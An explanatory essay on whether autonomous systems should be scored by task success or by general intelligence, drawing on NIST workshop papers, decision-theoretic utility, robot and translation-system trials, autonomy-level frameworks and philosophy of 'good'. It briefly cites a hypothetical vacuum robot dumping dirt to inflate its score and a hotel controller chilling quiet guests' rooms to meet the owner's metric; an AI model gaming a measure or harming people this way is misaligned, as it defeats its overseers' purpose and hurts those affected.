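# Measuring autonomous systems by task success or by general intelligence

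## Two ways to score an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal, without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner and a program that books a whole trip by itself. People who build or buy such systems can measure how good they are in two ways. They can choose a specific job and record how well the system does it. Or they can try to estimate how intelligent the system is in general, on the theory that a more intelligent system will do better at whatever job it is given.

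The two approaches can rank the same pair of machines in opposite orders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on performance metrics for intelligent systems (PerMIS) in August 2000. Alex Meystel drafted its white paper, *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, and eighteen other researchers added to his draft. Meystel imagines two devices that could control the temperature of a room. The first is "obtuse" and only keeps the temperature within a set interval, as a household thermostat does. The second can generalise from what it senses and form new concepts. It starts to interfere with the humidity and looks for patterns in the occupant's recent commands, which the occupant does not need, and it often controls the temperature less well. The user therefore asks what the merit of "intelligence" is if the job has not been done.

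This is a thought experiment. Meystel gives no measurements of either device, and a better-designed clever controller might have left the humidity alone. But the user's complaint makes sense, and it would still make sense if the second device had passed every possible intelligence test.

### The basic terms

The *environment* is everything outside the system that its actions affect or its inputs come from. In the room example, this is the air, the walls, the weather, and the occupant, who can adjust the dial. A *task* is an environment together with a rule that says what counts as doing well in it. "Keep this room between 20 and 22 °C" and "keep this room between 20 and 22 °C on as little electricity as possible" are different tasks in the same environment. The *assigned goal* is the outcome someone has given the system to achieve, here a room at a comfortable temperature. A *performance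 measure* is a rule that turns what happened in the environment into a score, such as the percentage of the day the room spent between 20 and 22 °C. To apply that rule, an evaluator needs a thermometer and a clock, but doesn't need to know what happens inside the controller.

Terms for intelligence describe the system itself. An *ability* is a lasting property that an observer infers from a system's success on many tasks and uses to explain that success. If one controller did well in a greenhouse, a hotel and a server room, which warm up and cool down quite differently, an engineer might credit it with an ability to forecast temperature. A *general intelligence measure* is a score meant to describe a system's competence without reference to a particular job. The familiar example is the human intelligence quotient. Testers originally computed it as mental age divided by actual age, times 100,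 so a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 120.

Competence can mean either skill at concrete problems, such as chess, or the ability to acquire such skills. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* makes this distinction and reserves the word "intelligence" for the ability to acquire skills. The two are closely linked in people but often not in machines. Many programs are very strong in one narrow domain and can learn little or nothing outside it.

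The meaning of "autonomous" was no more settled in 2000. In the NIST white paper's glossary, Thomas Whalen, a member of the workshop's advisory board, defines a system as autonomous if circumstances are likely to arise in which nobody can predict what it will do. That excludes thermostats. Lawrence Fogel's stricter definition, also in the glossary, requires the ability to generate one's own purposes without outside instruction, which almost no useful machine has. The definition at the head of this section is looser than both, since it includes thermostats, at the bottom of the range, and leaves the goal for somebody else to supply.

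### Performance against a specification

Meystel and his co-authors proposed two constructs, one for each way of scoring. One is the *vector of performance*, where a vector is an ordered list of numbers. The engineer lists the outputs that matter and the values that the specification requires of them, which define a zone in the space of possible results. The engineer then tests the system, records the measured outputs in the same order, and checks where the resulting point falls relative to the zone. Meystel and his co-authors treat the answer as a degree of membership in the zone rather than a plain yes or no, so a system just outside it counts as nearly meeting the specification.

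Suppose that over a month the thermostat keeps the temperature in its interval 98% of the time, and the humidity, which it does not control, is in a comfortable range 55% of the time. For the clever controller, the figures are 88% for temperature and 93% for humidity. Their vectors are (98, 55) and (88, 93). If the specification requires at least 95% on temperature and sets no requirement for humidity, the thermostat passes and the clever controller fails. If it requires at least 85% on temperature and at least 90% on humidity, the thermostat fails and the clever controller passes, although neither machine has changed.

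The second specification is plausible, because an earlier section of the white paper describes a very similar system. This "artificial climate system" for a hotel has to keep temperature and humidity within limits and also keep the guests comfortable. If nobody has specified how comfort depends on temperature and humidity, the system has to learn this by watching how often guests turn the ventilator, cooler or humidifier on and off, and under what conditions. The less often guests use the controls, the better the system is working. Adjusting the humidity and studying people's commands, which counted as meddling in the first room, are therefore part of the system's job in the hotel.

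The paper says that engineers always know, in numbers, which outputs are of interest. Yet nobody knows the hotel's comfort function, which is an output of interest, and the same section opens by explaining that designers turn to autonomous systems precisely because the list of variables is incomplete and the goals are clear only in outline. The paper does not resolve this tension. It also concedes a gap in the mathematics. Engineers know how to compare a single subsystem with its specification, but a complex machine is a hierarchy of subsystems, and the paper's authors had not yet given much thought to combining the results into a verdict on the whole machine.

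### The vector of intelligence

Even if a specification and a thermometer can settle which controller is better for a given room, there are reasons to want a second measure, some of them commercial. Evans and Messina (2000), in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems*, a paper for the same workshop, complained that buyers had no impartial reports comparing intelligent systems, and that sponsors could not predict which of several competing approaches would work in a new application. Research teams kept building components from scratch that others had already built.

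In the advisory board's e-mail debate before the workshop, printed in the proceedings as *The Preliminary Discussions* (2000), Meystel argued that a contest result shows only how a software package did on one concrete assignment, not how it would do on another. Its search or pattern-recognition parts might be excellent and worth reusing, or quite dumb, and you can't tell which from the score. He expected the "intelligence" of robots to develop as machine tools had. Forty years earlier, engineers had designed a separate control circuit for each metal-cutting machine, then found that one type of programmable controller could run them all. His correspondent, a Dr Kanayama, who worked on groups of unmanned vehicles, wanted to define the problem first, because a team of vehicles that is good at football may be bad at clearing mines.

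The *vector of intelligence* was Meystel's attempt to describe the reusable part. The NIST white paper lists 25 candidate properties for it, lettered (a) to (y), including how far back the system's memory reaches, how many objects it can store, how far ahead it plans, how quickly it responds and how large an area it attends to. The authors offer the list only as an example, and they introduce it by saying they are "still in limbo" about whether to measure such a vector or simply measure success and credit some of it to intelligence.

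The hesitation is easy to understand, because a higher number on the list does not always mean a more intelligent system. A system that links each object in its memory to a great many others may solve problems more slowly as a result, so the paper adds another property, the ability to choose the right depth of association. Similarly, too narrow a scope of attention misses large objects, and too wide a scope wastes effort on irrelevant ones. The paper has no rule for combining the 25 numbers into one. Several entries, including the number of variables in the problem and the user's own cost functions, are not even properties of the system.

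Sukhan Lee, another member of the board, doubted in *The Preliminary Discussions* that such a list could yield a measure, since its entries might be expressions of intelligence rather than what produces it. The white paper contains a more sympathetic reading, based on an analogy with building codes. A code specifies how thick a beam must be in order to keep the building from collapsing, and the thickness matters only because engineers have worked out how much load each thickness carries. On this reading, planning horizon and memory depth are also design parameters, which become informative once somebody has traced their connection to success, and in 2000 nobody had done that for intelligent machines.

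Walter Freeman, who modelled the dynamics of brains, thought the whole idea was backwards. He told the board that we infer intelligence from measurements of performance rather than measuring it. Meystel replied that this is true of everything we measure. That seems right, but an inference still needs evidence, and performance depends on more than intelligence. Evans and Messina give the example of a robot that crosses a pile of rubble to look for survivors. Its success is due partly to its mechanical design and partly to its software, and the performance score doesn't show how much each contributed.

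The organisers also asked the board what a difference between two systems' vectors of intelligence implies if their vectors of performance are the same, and whether that difference could be expressed in dollars. Whalen answered that once performance includes cost, benefit and risk, nothing else is economically interesting. That answer seems right for a job that is already fixed, but Meystel was worried about the next job, which nobody has specified or tested yet. A vector of intelligence is worth having if it helps to forecast success on that job. The white paper has no data on whether it does, and the choice between the two kinds of measure depends heavily on that evidence.

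NIST soon took a firmer position. In the white paper for the following year's workshop, NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2001), Messina, Meystel and Larry Reeker kept a vector of intelligence but insisted that evaluators first define the system's "job" and then ask how efficiently, effectively and robustly the system does it. They also ruled out broad tests of general knowledge or common sense.

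### A definition with a goal inside it

The workshop started from a definition that already tied intelligence to success. James Albus, a roboticist at NIST, had proposed it nine years earlier in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991). He wanted a definition wide enough to include a thermostat, a bee finding its way across a field and the most sophisticated computer anyone could ever build. He defined intelligence as the ability "to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". An action is appropriate if it makes success more likely, and success means reaching subgoals that serve the system's ultimate goal.

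The definition is based on probability, so one lucky result does not make a system intelligent. Its requirement of uncertainty is more doubtful. John Laird objected on the advisory board that chess has no uncertainty but still takes intelligence. Most importantly, the definition cannot be applied until someone specifies the goal. Albus stated explicitly that both the goal and the criteria of success come from outside the system. Natural selection sets them for animals, and designers, programmers and operators usually set them for machines.

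The goal of both controllers is a temperature between 20 and 22 °C. Adjusting the humidifier does not make that more likely, and makes it less likely if it interferes with temperature control. By Albus's definition, then, the thermostat acts more intelligently in that room than the clever controller. The white paper adopts his definition but, a few pages later, uses the word in a different sense when it calls the device that fails "very intelligent". In the e-mail debate, Meystel had sorted the board's opinions of what intelligence is into three: success in achieving a goal, self-sustaining functioning, and the capacity to infer and learn, which a system might have without ever functioning successfully. The clever controller is intelligent in the last sense but, in that room, not in the first.

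One could connect the two senses by counting the rooms and kinds of job in which a system succeeds, but this would bring back the goals that a general measure was meant to leave out. Even if the clever controller succeeded in more of them than the thermostat, someone would still have to decide which rooms and jobs to count and how much each one matters.

The score also depends on who sets the goal. Albus names designers, programmers and operators together, as if they would agree, but Fogel had already told the NIST authors that no metric of performance is absolute, because it always reflects what a particular party values. In the hotel, a manufacturer developed the controller, the owner deploys it, and the guests use it. The guests want to be comfortable. The owner, in the white paper, wants to use as little energy as possible while keeping complaints below a certain level. A controller that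 learns which guests never complain, and lets their rooms go cold at night, scores well by the owner's measure. A guest who lies awake at 17 °C but does not like to ring the front desk would score it differently. The manufacturer's specification may not mention the owner's measure or the guest's.

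## Scoring a system by its assigned task

The hotel owner and the guest in the cold room disagree about how much each result is worth. Decision theory has a standard way to write such a disagreement down. You list the outcomes that might follow when a system does its job, estimate how probable each one is, and ask a named party how much each is worth to them. Then you multiply each probability by the matching value, add up the products, and subtract what the system costs:

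U(s) = Σ P(o | s) × V(o) − C(s)

Here *s* is the system and *o* is an outcome. P(o | s) is the probability of that outcome when *s* does the job, and V(o) is its value to the named party, which is negative for harms. C(s) is the cost of buying and running *s*. The total, U(s), is the system's *task utility*.

An engineer can estimate the probabilities by running the system many times and counting the outcomes, but the values have to come from the people the score is for.

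### Two inspection robots

Suppose a company tests two robots on 100 inspections each in the same warehouse, and each completed inspection is worth 10. Robot A completes 92 and has one collision. Robot B completes 85 and has none. If a collision costs *c*, then before purchase and running costs, robot A has earned 920 − *c* and robot B has earned 850. Robot A is better only if a collision costs less than 70.

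If A knocked over a cardboard box, *c* might be 5, and A wins by 65. If it cracked a valve and stopped production for an hour, *c* might be 2,000, and B wins by 1,930. Because the ranking depends on the weights as well as the robots, two managers could agree on every entry in the log of all 200 inspections and still buy different robots without either making a mistake.

The score depends on which outcomes we count as well as on the penalty for a collision. So far, an inspection that a robot fails to complete has counted as zero. If each failure instead subtracts 5 because somebody has to do the inspection by hand, A's eight failures subtract 40 and B's fifteen subtract 75. A now scores higher than B as long as the penalty for a collision is less than 105.

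The operating conditions matter too. Suppose the floor was dry for half of the trial and wet for the other half. On the dry floor, A completed all 50 inspections and B completed 43. On the wet floor, both robots completed 42 of 50, and A had its collision. The totals are the same as before. On this evidence, a company with dry floors should buy A whatever a collision costs, because A had no collisions there. A company whose floors are always wet would get the same number of inspections from either robot, but would also get some collisions if it chose A.

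The choice of system also depends on the period the score covers. If a collision costs 30, A earns 40 more than B per hundred inspections, but A costs 400 more to buy. A needs 1,000 inspections to make up the difference, so B is the better choice for a contract of 600 inspections and A for one of 2,400.

The penalty for harm raises a harder problem, because an expected value lets enough small benefits outweigh any harm. If the penalty for injuring a worker is 50,000 and each inspection is worth 10, then 5,000 extra inspections offset one injury. Many people would reject that trade and consider any robot that injures someone unacceptable, however much work it does. But every robot that moves among people has some chance of injuring one of them, so a strict veto would rule out all such robots. In practice the veto has to become a maximum tolerable injury rate, and somebody has to choose that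 number too.

### Scoring results rather than conduct

The formula assigns values to what happens in the world. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig likewise advise designing the performance measure around what you want in the environment, rather than around how you think the system should behave. For example, they would give a robot vacuum cleaner a point for each clean square of floor at each moment, perhaps with deductions for electricity and noise. Scoring it by how much dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift may seem natural, but the robot could raise that score by emptying its bag onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

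A second reason to follow the advice is that people give autonomous systems jobs without knowing in advance what the right behaviour will be. The 2001 white paper from NIST gives the example of a robot that must collect the signatures a document needs. The robot has to work out who must sign, which may depend on the amount of money involved, and then find those people. If one of them is away, it has to decide whether to wait or ask somebody else with the same authority. If the vice president refuses to sign without more information, it has to get that information. An evaluator only needs to check whether the right signatures are on the document at the end of the day. Scoring the robot against a checklist of expected steps would penalise it for visiting an office that wasn't on the list.

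Scoring a system by its results is only as reliable as the evaluator's ability to tell good results from bad ones. The evaluator needs to check carefully whether a signature on a document is real, for example, because a document with a forged signature is a different outcome.

### Efficiency, effectiveness and robustness

NIST's white paper also defines three qualities that a score for a job should cover. Efficiency is how well the system does things right, and effectiveness is how well it does the right thing. Robustness is the degree to which it functions correctly with invalid inputs or in stressful surroundings.

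An inspection robot can have one of these qualities without the others. A robot that photographs every pipe in the building in an hour, on a single charge, is efficient, but it isn't effective if the company needed to know about the valves. A robot that photographs the valves perfectly but fails after the floor is mopped isn't robust. In the formula, effectiveness is reflected mostly in the probability of the valuable outcomes, efficiency mostly in the cost, and robustness in how much the probabilities worsen as conditions do.

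NIST expected an intelligent system, unlike an ordinary one, to learn from experience and either get better results in the same conditions or cope with a wider range of them. The white paper therefore recommends that a test include the system's improvement over time. A single trial in the first week would undervalue a robot that learned its way around a building by the fourth week.

Defence testers similarly distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A *measure of performance* describes a technical feature of the system, such as the distance at which a drone's camera can distinguish a truck from a car. A *measure of effectiveness* describes how well the mission achieved its purpose, such as the share of supply convoys that arrived safely when the drone flew ahead of them. Measures of performance are cheap to take and easy to repeat. Measures of effectiveness are much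 closer to what the army values, but they also depend on the drivers, the weather and the enemy, so a poor result may not be due to the drone. Testers need measures of effectiveness to know whether the system helps, and measures of performance to understand why.

### Technical scores and usefulness to soldiers

NIST built an evaluation method that measures both a system's technical performance and its utility. Schlenoff's *Applying the System Component and Operationally Relevant Evaluation (SCORE) Framework* (2010) describes how NIST evaluators used the method in ten trials for DARPA, the US military's research agency. SCORE separately tests a system's components, its individual capabilities and the whole system. The evaluators measure technical performance under controlled conditions, changing one variable at a time where they can. They assess *utility*, which Schlenoff defines as the value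 the application provides to its end user, by having soldiers use the system on realistic missions and then questioning them.

Six of the trials were for ASSIST, a programme to develop sensors that soldiers wear on patrol to help them report more accurately afterwards. In one technical test, systems had to identify gunshots and work out where they came from. The evaluators marked firing lines at about 50, 100, 200 and 300 metres and put up wooden structures to obstruct the sound. For the utility test, soldiers wore the equipment while they patrolled a mock village and searched a factory, and an intelligence officer then had to write a report on the state of the village before an election. Even a sensor that located every shot on the firing range might not have helped the officer write that report.

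The other four trials were for TRANSTAC, a programme to develop machines that let an English speaker and an Arabic speaker talk to each other when no interpreter is available. Each machine turns speech into text, translates the text, and reads the translation aloud. The trial design, which Schlenoff describes in detail, shows what each level of testing can find.

The evaluators began with offline tests, running the same set of about 3,200 utterances, which they had withheld from the developers, through every team's system. Software counted the speech recognition errors and compared the translations with reference versions, and bilingual judges rated the translations. *Odds of Successful Transfer of Low-Level Concepts* (Sanders et al., 2008) describes one of the judges' tasks. They marked each content word in the original, and each important quantifier and preposition, as successfully transferred,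 deleted or replaced by something else.

The evaluators next set the machine on a table in a quiet laboratory and tested it in live conversations, using 21 ten-minute scenarios. The English speaker had a list of questions, and the Arabic speaker had a paragraph of text containing the answers. The evaluators counted how often the question got across, how often the answer got across, and how often the English speaker reported having got the answer. Keeping these counts separate was sensible because a soldier can be satisfied with a conversation that misinformed him, and a user survey would record only his satisfaction.

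Finally, English speakers in body armour, helmets and gloves carried the machines outdoors for two scenarios of about fifteen minutes, with wind and background noise and no fixed list of questions. This part assessed only usefulness. The portable machines ran on different hardware from the laptops in the laboratory, and *Performance Evaluation of Speech Translation Systems* (Weiss et al., 2008) had noted that performance varied across the handheld and laptop prototypes. The evaluators therefore repeated three of the laboratory scenarios on the portable versions, so that they could tell whether poor results outdoors were due to the outdoor conditions or the hardware.

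They also tested a single capability, translating proper names, with scripted dialogues that had at least one name in every Arabic utterance. If a name didn't get through, the speakers could rephrase and try again. The score was the number of names they exchanged per unit of time. For a checkpoint, this is a better measure than the share of names the machine gets right the first time, because it gives credit to a machine that makes mistakes but lets people repair them quickly.

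Schlenoff reports no scores from any of these trials, so his article doesn't show how often the technical results and the soldiers' judgments disagreed. In *Applying Automated Metrics to Speech Translation Dialogs*, Condon, Phillips and colleagues (2008) analysed the January 2007 trial of English and Iraqi Arabic systems. They concluded that the results showed the value of analysing the systems in several ways, which suggests that no single automated score was a good enough substitute for all the other measures.

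### How autonomy differs from success

Autonomy needs a different scale from task success. A bomb-disposal robot with no autonomy can succeed at every job if a person controls it remotely, while a fully autonomous one can fail them all.

The best-developed attempt comes from a NIST-sponsored working group that included military laboratories and contractors. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a system by the missions it can perform, the environments it can perform them in, and how independent of humans it can be while performing them. Each of these axes has its own metrics. Mission complexity includes time limits, precision and the presence of adversaries. Environmental complexity includes terrain, weather, radio interference and the density of obstacles. Human independence includes the percentage of the mission that the machine's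 own processors plan and carry out.

ALFUS uses three axes because a scale that recorded only human involvement would rate a washing machine as highly autonomous, since it needs no human help during a wash. ALFUS would rate the machine high on human independence and very low on the other two axes.

The working group thought that a single index combining the three axes would probably oversimplify. Combining metrics within one axis is also difficult. In the group's worked example, one part of a reconnaissance mission scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2, for an overall score of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. But two perfect tens would score 11 out of 10, because the group divides by the number of metrics rather than the sum of the weights. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. They also pointed out that averaging can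 be the wrong operation. A vehicle with poor perception can't carry out complex tactics, however good its tactical software is, so the lower of the two scores counts.

Newman's *Coming to Terms* (2020), an article for the vertical-flight industry, rejects the whole idea of "levels of autonomy" as unsound and names ALFUS among its examples. The three axes of ALFUS avoid the washing-machine mistake, but they don't show a buyer how well a system does its job. To say that a system "can perform" a mission, you have to decide how often it must succeed, and ALFUS leaves that requirement to whoever writes the mission goals. ALFUS discusses performance as a possible "hidden" fourth axis. It also suggests that the risk in a mission grows with the gap between the capability the mission requires and the capability the system has. This would connect autonomy ratings to success, but ALFUS presents it as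 a postulate, without data.

The utility formula has no separate term for autonomy. A system that needs less supervision lowers the cost by saving operators' wages, and it may also change the probabilities by succeeding where a human can't reach it in time. How much this is worth depends on the job. Rebecca Grant's *The Autonomy Question*, a 2014 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, shows this for military drones. Operators of Reaper drones over Afghanistan could stay in nearly constant contact with them by satellite. But against an enemy who can hack or disrupt the link, a drone that finishes part of its mission alone could be invaluable.

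Grant quotes an Air Force Research Laboratory team, led by Bruce Clough, that had worked on measures of autonomy in 2002. The team reasoned that because it was designing algorithms to replace a pilot's decision functions, it should look for metrics among people who study how effectively humans perform. One obvious choice was the loop that Air Force pilots learn: observe, orient, decide and act. On this view, an air force needs somebody or something to make the pilot's decisions well, and the standard of comparison is the pilot's job rather than general intelligence. The team's definition of full autonomy was similarly practical. A fully autonomous drone receives goals from humans, turns them into tasks without help, and has the authority to make all the decisions, but it doesn't have to come up with its own goals.

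Larry Young, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, turned the comparison with a pilot into a formula and proposed several tests in *Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle "Intelligence"* (2007). In the simplest test, experienced pilots and drone operators watch a series of flights and guess whether software or a human is in control. They might look for cues such as abrupt changes of attitude and step-like movements. The test scores how the drone flies, so it has the weakness that Russell and Norvig warned about, since a drone could fly awkwardly in straight lines and still find the forest fire.

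Young's fourth test, the "fly-off", scores results. Software flies a set of missions, and human pilots fly the same missions in the same aircraft. Let *r* be the software's average mission success divided by the pilots'. If *L* is the drone's level of autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5 that depends on how much of an operator's attention it needs, then the intelligence score is

I = c × (1 + L) × (1 − e^(−d × r))

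where *c* and *d* are constants that the evaluator has to choose. The score rises with the success ratio but levels off, so a drone gains less and less from beating the pilots by a wider margin.

The ratio is the most useful part of the proposal. One difficulty with performance scores was that a robot's success on a rubble pile depends partly on its mechanical design. If software and pilots fly the same aircraft, the aircraft's own qualities largely cancel out in the ratio. Young adds that evaluators should also look at the two success rates separately. If both are low, the fault probably lies with the aircraft. The ratio alone would not show this, since software that succeeds 4% of the time looks twice as good as a pilot who succeeds 2% of the time.

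The rest of the formula combines autonomy and task success, which ALFUS keeps separate. With c = 10/6, which makes the highest possible score 10, and d = 1, a drone at autonomy level 5 that does as well as the pilots scores 6.3. A drone at level 2 that succeeds 50% more often than the pilots scores 3.9, and it could not score above 5 at any success rate. A fire service would prefer the second drone for finding fires if its operators don't cost too much. Young called the formula conjectural, and he assumed, without showing it, that a more autonomous vehicle needs more intelligence to succeed.

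In another paper, on high-altitude drones, Young (2007) weighs costs and benefits to decide whether autonomy is justified. An aircraft flying on another planet needs a great deal of autonomy because radio signals from Earth take too long to reach it. For a drone on Earth it is "not essential", though it may make new missions possible. The value of the same software can therefore depend on the aircraft's task.

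### Changed tasks and rare failures

Meystel's worry about the next job applies to every task score, and even a small change in the task can make a score worthless. Huang and colleagues mention that a large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge, while a small vehicle can cross the bridge but not the ditch. Even a thousand successful ditch crossings would be almost no evidence that a vehicle could cross a bridge. Young had the same worry about DARPA's Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles, which used particular missions and terrain. Controlled tests like SCORE's help a little. If testers have measured how translation errors increase with background noise, they can estimate performance in a market somewhat louder than the laboratory, but they can't make such estimates for variables they never changed.

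The other limit applies even when the task stays the same. Robot B had no collisions in 100 inspections. How often might it really collide? If the true probability of a collision is *p* and the inspections are independent, the probability of *n* inspections without a collision is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

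Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After *n* trials without a failure, you can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For B, that means a collision rate below about 3%. Suppose a collision costs 500. At a rate of 3%, collisions would cost an average of 15 per inspection, while B earns 8.5 per inspection. B's clean record therefore doesn't rule out that the company would be better off not using the robot. For A, with one collision in 100 inspections, a similar calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.7%, so the plausible ranges for the two robots overlap almost completely. If two equally safe robots had one collision between them in 200 inspections, each would be equally likely to have had it. The difference in completed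 inspections is also uncertain, at 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.5.

To show with the same confidence that a robot collides less than once in 1,000 inspections, you need about 3,000 inspections without a collision. For less than once in a million, you need about three million. These figures are also valid only if the robot doesn't change during the trial, but a robot that learns from experience, as NIST wanted, does change. Testers can't avoid the problem by checking every path through the software, because even non-intelligent software typically has far too many, according to NIST's white paper.

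Testers can save time by making difficult conditions more common. In Young's simulated missions, an observer can trigger failures and change the flight plan partway through, and each take-off has a set probability of being aborted on the runway. If the warehouse floor is wet in one of every 50 real inspections but in half of the test inspections, the testers learn about wet floors 25 times faster. They then have to weight the results to match the real rate of one in 50, which must come from the warehouse's own records. They also can't measure how the system handles a danger that nobody thought to include in the test.

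## Whether performance can be judged only against the developer's goal

The warehouse company scored its two inspection robots by what an inspection and a collision were worth to the company itself. The firms that built the robots had no say in those numbers. Yet it is natural to think that the builder has a special claim. A machine exists because somebody wanted it to do something, so surely the fair question about its performance is whether it does that thing. Written out as an argument, this has four premises:

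1. To perform well is to succeed.
2. Success needs a standard.
3. For an artefact, meaning a thing that somebody made on purpose, the standard is a goal.
4. That goal is the developer's.

If all four premises are true, we can judge a system's performance only against its developer's goal. The premises about success, standards and goals are roughly right once we state them more carefully, but the argument fails at the premise about the developer.

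### Performing well and succeeding

A rescue robot can search every corner of a collapsed building and find nobody because nobody was inside. A badly designed one can fall through a hole in the floor and land next to a survivor. The first robot performed better, even though only the second succeeded. H.-H. Bothe proposed a passage for NIST's 2000 white paper stating that success depends partly on the system's faculties and partly on other influences, which may be random or impossible to measure.

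"Performing well" must therefore mean making success likely, which is how Albus defined acting appropriately. It must also account for cost, as task utility does. Lawrence Fogel told the white paper's authors that the cost may be only that of operation, but can also include research, testing, purchase, installation and, occasionally, removal minus salvage value.

We also sometimes judge how somebody did a job rather than the result. A driving examiner fails a learner who reaches the destination but runs a red light, even on an empty road. But we can make that part of the task by defining success as arriving without breaking traffic rules. With these changes, the premise seems true.

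### Measurements that need no goal

An engineer can record a robot's speed, energy use and error rate without asking what anybody wants from the robot, so it may be possible to measure performance without a goal.

An engineer can measure speed and energy use without reference to a goal. A robot that moves at 1.2 metres per second and draws 90 watts does so whatever its purpose. An error rate, however, depends on a goal. Suppose a program sorts photographs of valves into "open" and "closed". It can make errors only because somebody has asked whether the valves are open. If the engineer had wanted to know which valves were rusty, the same output would be irrelevant rather than wrong.

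We need a goal to call one value better than another, even for speed or energy use. A faster ambulance is better, other things being equal, but a robot photographing valves takes blurred pictures if it drives past them too fast. Engineers test generators with a load bank, a device designed to use up electricity, so low energy use is not a virtue in every machine. Low energy use seems good in itself only because almost everyone who owns a machine has to pay for its power.

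The objection does give evaluators a practical reason to keep the full log. Measurements remain true when goals change, so evaluators can use the log to rescore a system for a new buyer, which they couldn't do with only a score such as "87 out of 100".

### What "good" depends on

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach called "good" an *attributive* adjective, one whose meaning depends on the noun it goes with. If you see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it's a car, you can combine the two reports to find out that it's a red car. But you can't find out that it's a good car by combining a report that it's good with a report that it's a car. "Big" works the same way, since a big flea is an animal but not a big animal.

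He compared "good" with "the square of". You can't multiply every number by the same number to get its square, but each number's square is fixed. Similarly, no one description fits all good things, but once you know that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity, what makes a good one doesn't depend on anybody's preferences. If you don't know what hygrometers are for, you only know how you could find out what a good one is.

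Judith Jarvis Thomson developed this idea in her book *Normativity* (2008), excerpted in NonZeroSum's *On Goodness and Normativity (Judith Jarvis Thomson)*. She called a kind *goodness-fixing* if being a thing of that kind sets the standard for being a good one. "Toaster" is such a kind, unlike "pebble", because anyone who understands what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does.

"Autonomous system" is mostly not a goodness-fixing kind, because you can know that something chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal without knowing what the goal is. The term isn't completely empty, though, in the way Geach thought "thing" and "event" were. A system that needs human help every five minutes is bad at being autonomous. *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991) lists several properties that make people see a system as autonomous, including robustness, varied behaviour,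 selective attention and the ability to carry on without detailed intervention. But an evaluator who scored these would be scoring autonomy rather than task success.

Whether an autonomous system is good can't be determined until someone specifies its job, just as the square of a number can't be calculated until someone gives the number. Calling the system a thermostat, an inspection robot or an interpreter specifies the job. Anyone who wants one score for all autonomous systems must either pick one job or combine the results of many.

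Philosophers disagree about how much Geach's argument proves. *Is anything just plain good?* (2015) describes two objections that his critics have converged on. One is that showing how people commonly use "good" doesn't prove that plain goodness makes no sense. The other is that even if the English word doesn't express a property of plain goodness, philosophers can still talk about the property. This dispute matters a lot in ethics but much less to someone choosing a robot, because a buyer told that a robot is "just plain good" would still need to know whether it can inspect valves, for example.

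Thomson also noticed that a thing can be good in some respect without being a good member of any kind. A person can be good with children, and an ingredient can be good for making cheesecake. Someone who calls a toaster good may mean that it is a good toaster, or that it is good for burning secret messages. A bomb-disposal robot that is too slow for real bombs might be very good for teaching students about robot arms. So even where a kind sets a standard, it isn't the only standard we can sensibly use.

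The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry gives the usual philosophical definition of an artefact as an object that somebody made intentionally, by modifying materials, to accomplish some purpose. That purpose is an obvious standard for judging the artefact. But we also judge artefacts by fire regulations and by other people's right not to be injured, even though meeting these standards is not what anybody built the artefact for. The premise that artefacts are judged against a goal would be uninformative if every standard counted as a goal, for example if we rewrote "must not block the fire exit" as a goal of keeping the exit clear. The premise is more useful, and plausible, if "goal" means only the artefact's main job.

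### Whose goal counts

Fogel denied that any metric of performance is absolute. In an e-mail to the NIST authors dated 30 May 2000, he wrote that measures of performance must be "from the point of view of some social entity". The same accomplishment might be of great value to Mr A and little value to Mr B. This is close to the claim that performance can be judged only against the developer's goal, but Fogel's "social entity" need not be the developer.

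Fogel's example shows that the worth of a result depends on who is judging, but not that success does. Once we agree that a robot's task is to get a document signed, Mr A and Mr B can check the document and agree on whether the robot succeeded, even if Mr B doesn't care. This is Geach's point about hygrometers. People can disagree about which tasks to set and how much to pay for them while agreeing on whether a system has done a particular task.

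Fogel also didn't say which social entity. If every measure reflects some party's view, it does not follow that every measure reflects the developer's view. NIST's 2001 white paper defines testing as evaluating a system's capabilities to satisfy "the expectations of the designer and the users". It does not explain what a tester should do if the designer and the users expect different things.

Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. In one month it makes 1,000 deliveries, and 960 of them arrive within ten minutes. On 120 of its return trips to the pharmacy it gets stuck in a doorway, and a nurse spends 15 minutes freeing it. On 30 trips it holds up a patient's bed in the corridor.

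The manufacturer promised that 95% of deliveries would take less than ten minutes, and by that standard the robot has succeeded. The hospital wants to save staff time. If each delivery saves a porter six minutes, the robot has saved porters 100 hours and taken 30 hours from nurses, for a net gain of 70 hours. The nurses, who use it, have only lost time. Patients in the corridor, who never chose to deal with the robot, find it a nuisance. If it once parked in front of a fire exit, it also broke a safety rule, and an inspector will not excuse the breach because 960 deliveries were prompt.

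All of these verdicts fit the same log, so why should the manufacturer's be the only one about performance?

We can judge how well something works without blaming whoever made it, so fairness to developers doesn't require judging performance only against their goals. It would be unfair to blame a hammer's maker because the hammer is bad at driving screws, or the robot's manufacturer because the robot gets stuck in hospital doorways narrower than the manual allows. But the robot still performs badly in that hospital, and a manager deciding whether to keep it needs to know that.

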